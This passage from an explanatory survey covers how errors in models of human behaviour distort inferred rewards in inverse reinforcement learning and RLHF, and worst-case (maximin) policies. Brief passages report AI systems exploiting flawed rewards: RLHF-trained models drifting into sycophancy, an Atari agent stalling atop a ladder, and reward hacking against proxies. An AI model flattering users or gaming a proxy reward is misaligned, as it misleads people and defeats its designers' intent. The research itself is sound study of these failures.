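| Assumed discount factor | L after 5 steps is at least | L after 50 steps is at least |
|---|---|---|
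| 0.99 | 1.05 S | 1.65 S |
| 0.98 | 1.11 S | 2.75 S |
| 0.9 | 1.69 S | 194 S |

Suppose her discount factor is 0.99 and L is worth 1.2 S to her. An observer who assumes 0.9 concludes that L is worth at least 1.69 S. If a helper using that estimate must choose between getting her S for certain and a 70% chance of L, both immediately, it will take the gamble, which it values at 1.18 S or more but which is worth only 0.84 S to her.

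All three standard models assume that a reward loses the same proportion of its weight with each step of delay. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that people instead discount *hyperbolically*, so that the weight falls quickly at first and more slowly later. If so, no single discount factor is correct. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* gives this as an example of the kind of mismatch that a learning method has to be robust to.

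In the usual formula, a reward D steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kD). With k = 0.2, the weight is 1/2 after 5 steps and 1/11 after 50. An observer who fits an ordinary discount factor to the person's five-step choices gets about 0.87 per step, which implies a weight of 1/1,024 after 50 steps. If she gives up an immediate reward worth S for one 50 steps away, the later reward is worth at least 11S to her, but the observer infers that it is worth at least 1,024S.

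With ordinary discounting, the error in these examples at least grows smoothly. Assuming a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99 raises the estimate by 5% over five steps and by 66% over 50. But we have assumed that S is known and that nothing else along the way carries reward, which rules out potential shaping.

Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) showed that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, none of the three standard models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, as long as actions affect what happens next. The same holds for the transition probabilities. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), had proved that getting either of these wrong can prevent nearly any model from recovering exactly the right optimal policies. They presumed then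 that almost correct values would give a ranking of policies similar to the true one, but the 2024 paper showed that this is not guaranteed.

The proof uses the ambiguity that appears when an observer carries rewards over to a new environment. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, the observer gives the same answer for both, so her error can stay below 0.5 for both only if they are less than 1 apart. Because she and the person have different discount factors, at least one of them must differ from the one we use to evaluate policies. If the person's differs, some reward functions with the same behaviour are almost exactly 1 apart, because shaping that has no effect on behaviour under one discount factor can change how policies rank under another. If the observer's differs, the same problem arises among the reward functions that fit the behaviour under her model.

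When the error in the discount factor is small, these pairs involve extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate's appendix shows that assuming people don't have such rewards isn't enough by itself to avoid the problem. Even an ordinary reward function produces the same behaviour as others that disagree with it badly, and the learning method might return one of those. A method that favours ordinary reward functions isn't enough by itself either, because it will be wrong about anyone whose reward function is unusual.

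The negative results may no longer apply if the true reward function belongs to a restricted class and the method searches only that class. For example, no two reward functions that reward only a single transition differ by shaping. Requiring that rewards don't depend on the next state rules out S′-redistribution, though a combination of redistribution and shaping is still possible.

Skalse and Abate still think that restricting the class changes little overall. For softmax to recover the exact ranking within a restricted class, a person with the true transition probabilities would have to act just like someone with the assumed ones and a different β, which is a demanding condition. Their probabilistic guarantee also requires the model to be robust within the class, which they don't prove for any realistic class.

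An approximate answer is easier to get. If the commuter cares only about minutes, a one-percentage-point error in her chance of making the connection shifts the value of changing trains by 0.27 minutes. The worst-case theorems don't show how often real errors have effects closer to this than to a complete reversal.

Skalse's criterion was that the error in the rewards should stay in proportion to the error in the model, and in the worst case it doesn't. He and Abate recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously rather than giving it up, checking the inferred rewards carefully and perhaps combining behaviour with other sources of data. They also suggest that systems could act conservatively, assuming their reward function may be wrong.

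### Mistaking means for ends

An observer can also go wrong by treating a judgement about the long run as a judgement about the present. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, a helpful assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

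They call this error *conflation*. Let r be the true reward of each state, and let V be its long-run value, which includes everything the person can expect to follow from it. Apart from a change of scale or level, a conflated reward function is a mixture of the two:

(1 − κ) r + κV

The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that even a little conflation can lead to the worst possible result, even though conflation rewards a system for reaching states that people consider valuable.

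We can retell their example as a story about a person who wants a holiday. At each step at work, she has a 1 in 15 chance of getting away to the airport queue, where each step is worth −1 to her. From the queue she can go on holiday, which is worth 20 and lasts one step, and then she returns to work. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and brings her 19, or 1.12 per step. She could also stay in the queue forever, which brings her −1 per step, the worst possible result.

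| State | True reward | Long-run value, relative to work | Learned reward with κ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airport queue | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Holiday | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

The queue has a high long-run value because the holiday comes next. With κ at 0.15, a system that maximises the learned reward keeps her in the queue, because it gets 1.7 per step that way and only 1.3 by sending her on holiday whenever it can.

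In this example, any κ above about 0.13 has the same effect. If the holiday is worth 1,000 and the chance of getting away is 1 in 1,000, a κ of just over 0.002 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small κ is, the system does as badly as possible if the final reward is large enough and the wait for another chance is long enough.

This is consistent with the earlier result that potential shaping is harmless, even though shaping also moves reward to earlier states. Shaping adds reward when the person enters a valuable state and removes it when they leave. The translator's walking reward worked this way, so she had nothing to gain by going back and forth. Conflation, however, adds reward again for every step spent in the valuable state.

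A common method of learning rewards can produce this error. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they prefer the clip with more total reward. But people also care about where a clip ends up. Suppose each clip is a single step and both start in the same state. A person who thinks ahead will compare the long-run values of the two end states, while the method treats her choice as a comparison of the immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward is exactly V plus a constant. In the holiday example, a system trained this way would keep her in the queue even if the holiday were worth only 1.08. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

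Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes what looks like a real case from Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 study of Atari games. They trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge, partly from people's choices between clips. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy attributes this to conflation, since reaching the top is valuable only as a step towards the key.

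The theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever some highly rewarding states are impossible to visit often and some states with high value but poor reward are easy to stay in, but they haven't proved this. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases, where a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V.

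One possible solution is to change the behaviour model. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed a model in which people judge a clip by its total reward plus the long-run value of the state where it ends. The method learns both the reward r and the value V from people's choices, but Marklund and colleagues warn that it may be too difficult to separate the two perfectly.

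## What have experiments with wrong models of people found?

The worst-case theorems show that a small error in the behaviour model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers infer rewards with a model they know to be wrong and measure how far off the result is. They usually simulate the person. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that measuring the error requires knowing what the person really wants, and that researchers could only learn this about a real person by making the kind of assumption they are trying to test.

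### A tiny bias and a huge error

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They describe the reward function by a few numbers, written θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded behaviour most probable under her model. They measure the error in the rewards by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one, and the error in the model by the *KL divergence* between the person's real choice probabilities and the predicted ones. KL divergence is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, and it is zero when they match.

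The discouraging result comes with an example, retold here with a dimmer switch. A man can set the switch anywhere from 0 to 1, and θ describes which end he likes. He follows the softmax model, except that if he likes the low end, he is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a value in one tiny interval near the top. If the interval is a trillionth of the switch's range, he picks a value in it less than once in 1,000 tries, so the model is almost perfect. But if the only recorded choice falls in that interval, the observer concludes that he likes the top end, which is close to the largest error she could make.

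Hong and colleagues prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can make the squared error in the inferred θ exceed half its largest possible value. A person for whom this happens exists for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded choices. Hong and colleagues doubt that it happens in practice, because the person's quirks would have to fall exactly on the choices the observer recorded.

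Their encouraging result depends on a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising θ makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Most simple biases seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found an exception in a small grid where going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

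With plenty of data, the argument is short. The observer picks the θ that fits best, so the true θ can't fit worse than her choice by more than the KL divergence. Strong log-concavity means that moving a distance d from the best fit worsens the fit by at least (c/2)d², for some positive number c. Therefore

(distance between inferred and true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

For small errors in the predicted probabilities, the KL divergence grows with the square of the error. The distance therefore grows at most roughly in proportion to the error, as Skalse hoped.

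This result is less reassuring when c is small. Suppose θ is the utility gap between tea and coffee, and β is 1. Then 2/c is 8 if the person picks each drink half the time, but about 20,000 if she picks tea on 99.99% of mornings. If potential shaping is possible, c is zero, because some changes in θ don't affect the fit. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the behaviour determines θ.

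They also bound the KL divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but the bound is loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it comes to 200, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

Their experiments were more reassuring. In three small grids, a simulated walker could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1. The walker either underestimated how often she would slip or gave the future too little weight, and the observer had to infer the goal's value. The error in the inferred value rose gradually with the KL divergence. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the observer inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly.

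Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-optimal flying therefore misjudged where they wanted to land. The observer's error shrank steadily as the researchers mixed more of the human policy into the observer's model of the players.

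Each of these tasks had only one unknown number, so the observer could overestimate or underestimate it but could not confuse one kind of motive with another. This probably explains why learners caused fewer problems here than in the theory of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

### The short-sighted walker

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They scored the observer by *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability she ends up giving to the true reward function, so lower scores are better.

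One example is a walker in a 5 by 5 grid, with a large reward beyond a hole and a small reward closer by. A rational walker always takes the detour round the hole to the large reward, whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing. A walker who looks only five steps ahead goes for the small reward whenever it is worth anything. An observer who knows that the walker is short-sighted can therefore learn from the route whether the small reward has any value, which she could not learn from a rational walker.

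If she assumes softmax instead, she wrongly concludes from the same route that the small reward the walker chose must be nearly as good as the large one. A walker who looks at most four steps ahead doesn't know the large reward is there.

In 20 random environments, every kind of irrationality except a distorted sense of gains and losses could be more informative than perfect rationality, provided the observer had the exact model. But when the observer assumed that everyone followed a softmax model, she often did worse than if she had ignored the behaviour and kept her prior, because a wrong model can make her confident in the wrong answer. With 64 candidate reward functions, an even prior has a log loss of 4.2, while an observer who is 99.9% sure of the wrong one has a log loss of at least 6.9.

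A driving simulation gave similar results. Four candidate reward functions differed in how the driver valued speed, and the driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. An observer who knew the planning horizon had log losses of 0.69, 0.82 and 1.38, equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of about 50%, 44% and 25%. The last is about what guessing among the four would give. The observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver because that driver merged in much the same way under every reward function. The loss in driving performance was smaller. When a second method inferred the rewards and a simulated car used them to drive, the car's normalised returns were 0.94, 0.98 and 0.86.

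The observer often did better by modelling the right kind of irrationality than by assuming softmax choice, even when she got its strength wrong. She also did better when she modelled a driver or walker with a fixed planning horizon as someone who discounts the future heavily, which is a different kind of short-sightedness.

### The wrong list of options

An observer with a correct model of how a person chooses can also infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

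The test used simulated people in four grids containing lava and a goal worth 2. The person picked the best route on her list, and the robot interpreted her choice using its own list. Regret is how much less the robot then earned than it would have with the right list, so negative regret means the error helped.

| The robot's list, compared with hers | Best route is on | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
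| Leaves out some of her options | both lists | 0.04 |
| Adds options she didn't have | both lists | −0.04 |
| Does both | both lists | −0.001 |
| Adds options she didn't have | the robot's list only | 0.23 |
| Does both | the robot's list only | 2.06 |

The errors in the top two rows cancel exactly. If she would pick the same route from either list, swapping her list with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. On average, such errors are harmless if both kinds are equally common. The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7.

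In those cases the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. Suppose the tea drinker is in an unfamiliar kitchen that has only water and vinegar, so she drinks the water. An observer who thinks she could have had tea, coffee or water concludes that she likes water best, which reverses her real ranking. Adding vinegar to the observer's list would at least give it an option worse than the one she chose. In the simulated version, the person had two terrible routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the worse route and included several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long routes.

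Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because the worst results occur only when the list leaves out some of the person's real options. But a long list is still not safe. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests ending there. The robot's list included every route she considered, plus one that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. The robot's regret was 0.67.

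### Learning the planner from data

An observer could try to learn the behaviour model instead of guessing it. Behaviour alone can't reveal an unknown planner, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for assumptions that would make the planner learnable. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, and either that the observer knows the true rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They then trained a neural network to predict the person's policy from rewards, and searched for the rewards that made the network reproduce the person's behaviour.

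The experiments used 12 simulated demonstrators in random 14 by 14 grids. Six chose without noise. Of these, one was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two discounted hyperbolically in different ways. The other six were the same except that they chose by softmax. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a good planner obtains when it plans with the inferred rewards. This table shows the average scores within each group.

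| How the observer models the person | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on softmax behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on the person, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network trained on the person, assumed near-optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assuming optimal choice | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was the safest choice for an observer who didn't know which group she was observing. But compared with the better fixed assumption for each group, it scored no higher on demonstrators without noise and only 1 to 7 points higher on those with noise. Because the network could only approximate planning, the exact calculation did even better on the demonstrators without noise, although its assumption was wrong for five of the six. Shah and colleagues concluded that this approximation lowered performance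 more than learning the biases raised it.

In the same experiments, the observer's score depended heavily on which error it made. Ignoring a systematic bias lowered the exact calculation's score by at most 11 points, but ignoring softmax noise in an otherwise perfect demonstrator cut it from 98% to 9%. The biases probably did little harm because most of the biased walkers still ended up at the best square, and an observer who finds that square can go there and stay.

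When no rewards were known in advance, the method had to assume that people are near-optimal. Without that assumption, planning with the inferred rewards earned only about 3% of the maximum reward. Yet this version predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that assumed near-optimality. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the one with useless rewards.

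### When people judge clips of behaviour

More recent work mostly studies *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the method of inferring rewards from people's choices between clips. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that the usual model compares the clips' total rewards and ignores whether the behaviour was good. If every step has a reward of −1, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each equally often.

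Another proposal is that people compare clips by regret, meaning how much each clip loses by departing from the best actions. When real people compared clips from a grid game, the regret model predicted their answers better than the model it was meant to replace. The rewards inferred with it also led to policies that matched people's interests better. One weakness of the regret model is that it assumes people can recognise the best action when they see it.

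Changing how people behave can also close the gap between model and behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with real participants in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, without trying to change what they wanted. Participants followed the intended model closely when the screen showed them the totals or regrets that the model uses, but a designer can only show these if the reward function is already known. Training participants to follow a model also worked well in the game where they learned it, but in a new game they stopped following one of the two models, perhaps from fatigue. Rewording the question helped only in some cases.

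People's judgements also depend on what they think the machine can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A person who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car actually drives badly, it may go off the edge after being trained on her answers.

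In the simulated version, an agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 when the rater knew this, but only 3.49 when the rater thought it moved at random 10% of the time. Accurate beliefs usually, but not always, gave the best result. An agent that did move at random 10% of the time earned 3.11 when raters thought it never did, and 1.47 when they knew the true rate.

They also ran an experiment with real people, who were randomly assigned to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it crashing, or no video. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving. After inattentive participants were excluded, each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crash chose caution more often than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

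Because the assignment was random, the two groups presumably wanted the same things from a car. A model that leaves out beliefs would still infer that one group valued caution more.

### Votes on chatbot answers

Language models raise the same problem, since developers train them on people's choices between two answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows theoretically that if raters favour answers that agree with them, the learned reward favours agreement too, even when the softmax model fits the raters' choices perfectly. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the reward is right. Some flaws don't come from the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as wordiness had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with those of people.

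Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studied what happens when some comparisons are harder to judge than others. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, because C has an obvious flaw next to B. The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But softmax with a single β gives each answer one score, and no three scores fit these percentages. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit is about 1.1 for B, 1.0 for A and 0 for C, which wrongly ranks B above A.

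To see whether real votes have this problem, Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site that collects people's choices between models' answers. Giving each model a single score could not explain the results (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per vote. The evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The pattern could also arise because different people ask different questions.

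But a small misfit doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If people chose A over B and A over C 52% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the misfit would also be about 0.003 bits, and softmax would still rank B first. Nobody knows the true quality of the models in the Arena, so we can't tell from the votes whether any of them are in the wrong order.

Xing also examined a task with a known right answer, in which 25 real people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The coefficient β, measured from their choices, varied sixfold between people, from 0.45 to 2.70. Their response times provided information that their choices did not, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times might therefore help to distinguish someone who barely prefers one option to the other from someone who is bad at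 choosing, though Xing's evidence comes from judging angles rather than rating answers.

The largest effects came from a simulation of raters with systematic biases. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) took questions that tend to trigger known biases, such as anchoring, and paired a correct answer to each with one that showed the bias. They trained a small language model on labels that often favoured the biased answer, once with β fixed at 1 and once with a separate β for each label. In the second case, another language model estimated how likely each label was to reflect a bias, and the method lowered β accordingly.

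| Biased labels for each sound one | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, separate β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model was right 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training with three biased labels for each sound one therefore made it far worse, and other fixed values of β didn't help. We should expect this, since a different β only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. To reverse the ranking, the method has to give a biased label less than a third of the β it gives a sound one.

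The improvement depended on how often the judge recognised the bias. Compared with the fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The method adds an assumption about which choices are mistakes, so it can only correct mistakes that the judge recognises.

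### Which errors were harmless?

The worst failures occurred when a person chose a worse option more often than a better one and the observer's model allowed no explanation other than preference. This happened with the short-sighted walker, the shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts and the biased raters. These failures are consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem about softmax, whose guarantee holds only if the person chooses the best actions most often. Their result for optimal choice also fits the experiments, since softmax noise alone in a demonstrator's choices was enough to ruin the exact calculation.

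The softmax theorem doesn't apply to Xing's three answers, because no reward function reproduces those choices exactly. Here too, though, the reversal happens because β varies from one comparison to the next.

In experiments, modelling a person's discount factor or her beliefs about the odds wrongly often did only mild damage, although the theorems allow such errors to do great damage. These findings are compatible because the proofs rely on reward functions that differ by potential shaping or S′-redistribution, and the experiments left little or no room for either. Hong and colleagues' observer had one number to infer, Chan and colleagues' had 64 candidates in the random environments and 25 in the grid, and Shah and colleagues allowed rewards to depend only on the square. Such limits are easy to justify in a grid where the researcher placed the rewards herself, but harder to justify for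 a language model's reward model, which in Horter and colleagues' main experiment started from a network with 7 billion parameters.

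## What happens if a system acts for the worst case in the set?

One rule for acting while many reward functions still fit a person's behaviour is *maximin*, which chooses the policy whose lowest utility across the set is highest. If F is the feasible set and U(π, R) is the utility of policy π under reward function R, the system solves

max over π of [ min over R in F of U(π, R) ]

Researchers usually describe this as a game in which the agent chooses a policy, then an imaginary adversary picks the reward function in F under which that policy does worst. The agent's best choice is often to randomise, as in the coin toss between tea and coffee when either might be the good drink.

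### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used a game like this to teach a simulated car to drive. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that more of each feature is better. In their simulator the features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The agent didn't know the weights, only that none was negative and that they added up to 1. If μ(π) lists the discounted total of each feature under policy π, and μ_E lists the demonstrator's totals, the agent solves

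max over π of [ min over w of ( w · μ(π) − w · μ_E ) ]

This differs from maximin over the feasible set in two ways. The adversary can choose any allowed weights w, including weights under which the demonstrator's behaviour is far from optimal, so her behaviour serves only as a benchmark. The agent also maximises its worst-case *gain* over her, not its worst-case utility. The best worst-case gain can't be negative, because the agent could always copy her. It is positive if some policy gets more of every feature than she does. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng matched the demonstrator's feature totals, so its policy's utility was guaranteed to be close to hers, even when hers was low.

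A simple loop solves the game. It starts with equal weights on the features and finds the best policy for those weights. It then lowers the weights on features where the policy does well compared with the demonstrator, raises them where the policy does badly, and repeats with the new weights. The final policy is to follow one policy chosen at random from all the rounds. If μ_E is set to zero, the same loop maximises worst-case utility outright and needs no demonstrator.

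The table shows how each method drove, with collisions and departures from the road counted per second.

| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | The demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Matching her totals | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Worst-case gain | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, tries to crash | The demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
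| | Matching her totals | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Worst-case gain | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Worst-case utility | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The two goals lead to different driving. After watching the fast demonstrator, the agent kept driving fast and had a collision every two seconds, whereas it had none without a demonstrator. It drove fast because the adversary could put all the weight on speed, and an agent that drove any slower would then do worse than the demonstrator. An agent that maximises its worst-case utility outright is not compared with the demonstrator.

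Most of the improvement over the demonstrators came from knowing that collisions are bad. When it is unclear whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend listing both the feature and its opposite. If this is unclear for every feature, the best worst-case gain is zero and the agent just imitates the demonstrator. The same reversal of rewards explains why every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum when any reward function is possible.

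### The worst reward that fits the behaviour

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use expert behaviour to determine which reward functions the adversary may choose. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, but the weights can be anything from −1 to 1. Weights w are consistent with an expert if, under w, no policy beats hers by more than a set limit ε. Kim and colleagues later placed the same condition on their demonstrators. The agent then maximises its worst-case utility over all consistent weights. It can also learn from several experts, each with their own ε, if they share the same weights. The experts can have worked in different environments.

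Huang and colleagues give an example with two routes and two reward functions.

| | First reward function | Second reward function | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's route | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Other route | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Other route's gain over the expert | −10 | +20 | −10 |

With ε set at 25, both reward functions are consistent with the expert's choice, because she loses nothing under the first and 20 under the second. Maximin chooses the other route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70. Syed and Schapire's rule chooses the expert's route, because the other could score 10 lower than hers.

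So maximin can depart from what the expert did even when some reward function makes her exactly right. Departing loses 10 in reward if she was right and recovers 20 if she was wrong by 20. The agent doesn't need to decide which is more likely, but it relies on ε being a true upper bound on her mistakes.

### How to find the maximin policy

This game is hard to solve directly because both sides have too many options to list. Huang and colleagues write it as a search for the largest number z such that some policy earns at least z under every consistent w. This is a linear programme with infinitely many conditions, but software can solve it without listing them, provided it has a routine that checks a proposed answer and returns one condition that the answer violates, if there is any.

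Ordinary planning supplies this routine for the weights. Given a proposed w, a standard reinforcement learning program finds the best policy under w. If that policy beats the expert by more than ε under w, the routine rejects w and returns the comparison as the condition that w violates. A similar routine checks whether any policy can produce a proposed list of feature totals.

The exact algorithm uses these routines in the *ellipsoid method*, which encloses all possible answers in an ellipsoid and tests the centre. If the centre breaks a condition, that condition rules out everything on one side of the centre, and the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around what is left. The number of steps grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, but the algorithm is slow in practice because answering each query takes another run of the ellipsoid method.

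Their faster algorithm plays the game over and over:

1. The agent adds up all the weights that the adversary has chosen so far, adds a random nudge, and finds the best policy for the total.
2. The adversary adds up the feature totals of all the agent's policies so far, adds its own random nudge, and picks the consistent weights that make the sum worth least.
3. After T rounds, the agent picks one of its T policies at random and follows it.

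The nudges stop either side from becoming predictable enough for the other to exploit. With high probability, the final policy's worst case after T rounds falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. On a 50 by 50 grid with 25 features, the loop seemed to settle after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

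The adversary must also choose one reward function for the whole course of events. Huang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, inverse reward design, which takes the worst case separately for each step or each trajectory. They think that may be too pessimistic. Suppose a walk crosses a field and a wood, and one is worth 1 and the other −1, but the agent doesn't know which. Under any single reward function that fits, the walk is worth 0. If the adversary can choose again at every step, the field and the wood are both worth −1, so the walk is worth −2 and the agent stays at home.

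### Terrain the expert never saw

Huang and colleagues tested the faster algorithm on grids with different kinds of terrain. The expert crossed a 10 by 10 grid with four kinds, which carried penalties between 0.1 and 0.5 per step, to reach a goal with a reward of 10. The agent then had to cross a 50 by 50 grid that also contained a fifth kind. They set ε at 0.5. A comparison agent was given the true penalties for the first four kinds and was assigned a random penalty between 0 and 1 for the fifth.

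In 100 runs, the maximin agent never entered the fifth terrain, while the guessing agent sometimes crossed it. The expert's behaviour gives no evidence about terrain she never encountered, so the adversary can always give that terrain the lowest weight allowed. On the rest of the map, the maximin agent favoured the same kinds of terrain as the expert. When it had a 10% chance of slipping in a random direction at each step, it kept further away from the fifth terrain, though it sometimes slid onto it.

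Avoiding the new terrain would be desirable if it were a swamp, but maximin would have avoided it just as carefully if it had been the best road on the map. The test compared how much of each route lay on each kind of terrain. The researchers kept only maps on which the agent could still reach the goal under every consistent reward function, so the test doesn't show what the agent would do if the new terrain blocked every route.

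A second test used cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. Huang and colleagues added a blue zone to the left of the centre and a yellow zone to the right. One expert had trained with only the blue zone, which carried a penalty of 2 per step, and another with only the yellow zone, which gave a reward of 2 per step. The agent had to act with both zones present, without being told the penalty or reward for either.

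After learning from the first expert alone, the agent stayed in a narrow band just right of the centre. The expert had avoided blue and never seen yellow, so the agent avoided both. When it learned from both experts, it used a wider range that extended further to the right, because the second expert's behaviour had ruled out the reward functions under which yellow was harmful. Adding an expert can only remove reward functions from the adversary's choices, so no policy's worst case can get worse, provided every ε is large enough to keep the true reward function in the set.

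### Limits on the adversary

Both methods limit the size of the weights, and maximin needs such a limit. Subtracting a constant from every reward, however large, doesn't change a person's behaviour, so over the full feasible set every policy has a worst-case utility of minus infinity.

Measuring regret instead removes this problem, because the million cancels out, but regret can still be unbounded. Suppose the tea drinker goes somewhere with a drink she has never tried. Whichever drink a helper serves, the other might have been better by any amount. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some problems like this one every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so all policies tie.

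*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops a general worst-case approach for choosing among the rewards that fit. It includes an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that judges which of two policies a person would prefer, with guarantees on how much data and computation it needs. In a later, more critical paper, they restrict each reward to between −1 and 1 when stating the worst-case rule, and note that nobody knows what bias this introduces compared with another limit.

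Another way to limit the adversary is to start from a rough reward function. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that a designer has written a *proxy* reward that has a known correlation r with the true reward in the situations that some reference policy visits. The agent maximises its worst-case utility over every reward function with this correlation and a fixed average and spread.

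Suppose the reference policy serves tea, coffee and water equally often, and the proxy scores them 1, 0 and −1. If r is 0.5, one reward function that fits ranks coffee highest, tea exactly at the average and water lowest, so always serving tea guarantees no improvement over the reference policy. Serving tea on two mornings out of three and coffee on the third guarantees a gain of 0.41 standard deviations of the true reward. Always serving tea becomes the maximin choice only when r is above 0.87. With a less reliable proxy, the agent raises the proxy score above the reference policy's but does not maximise it.

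Correlation does not constrain the reward for anything the reference policy never does, so the adversary can make the reward for a fourth drink arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues' guarantee therefore applies only to policies that stick to things the reference policy sometimes does. Across five simulated environments, their agents had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that relies on a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. Their returns were also higher on average and varied less over a wide range of correlations.

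### What caution costs

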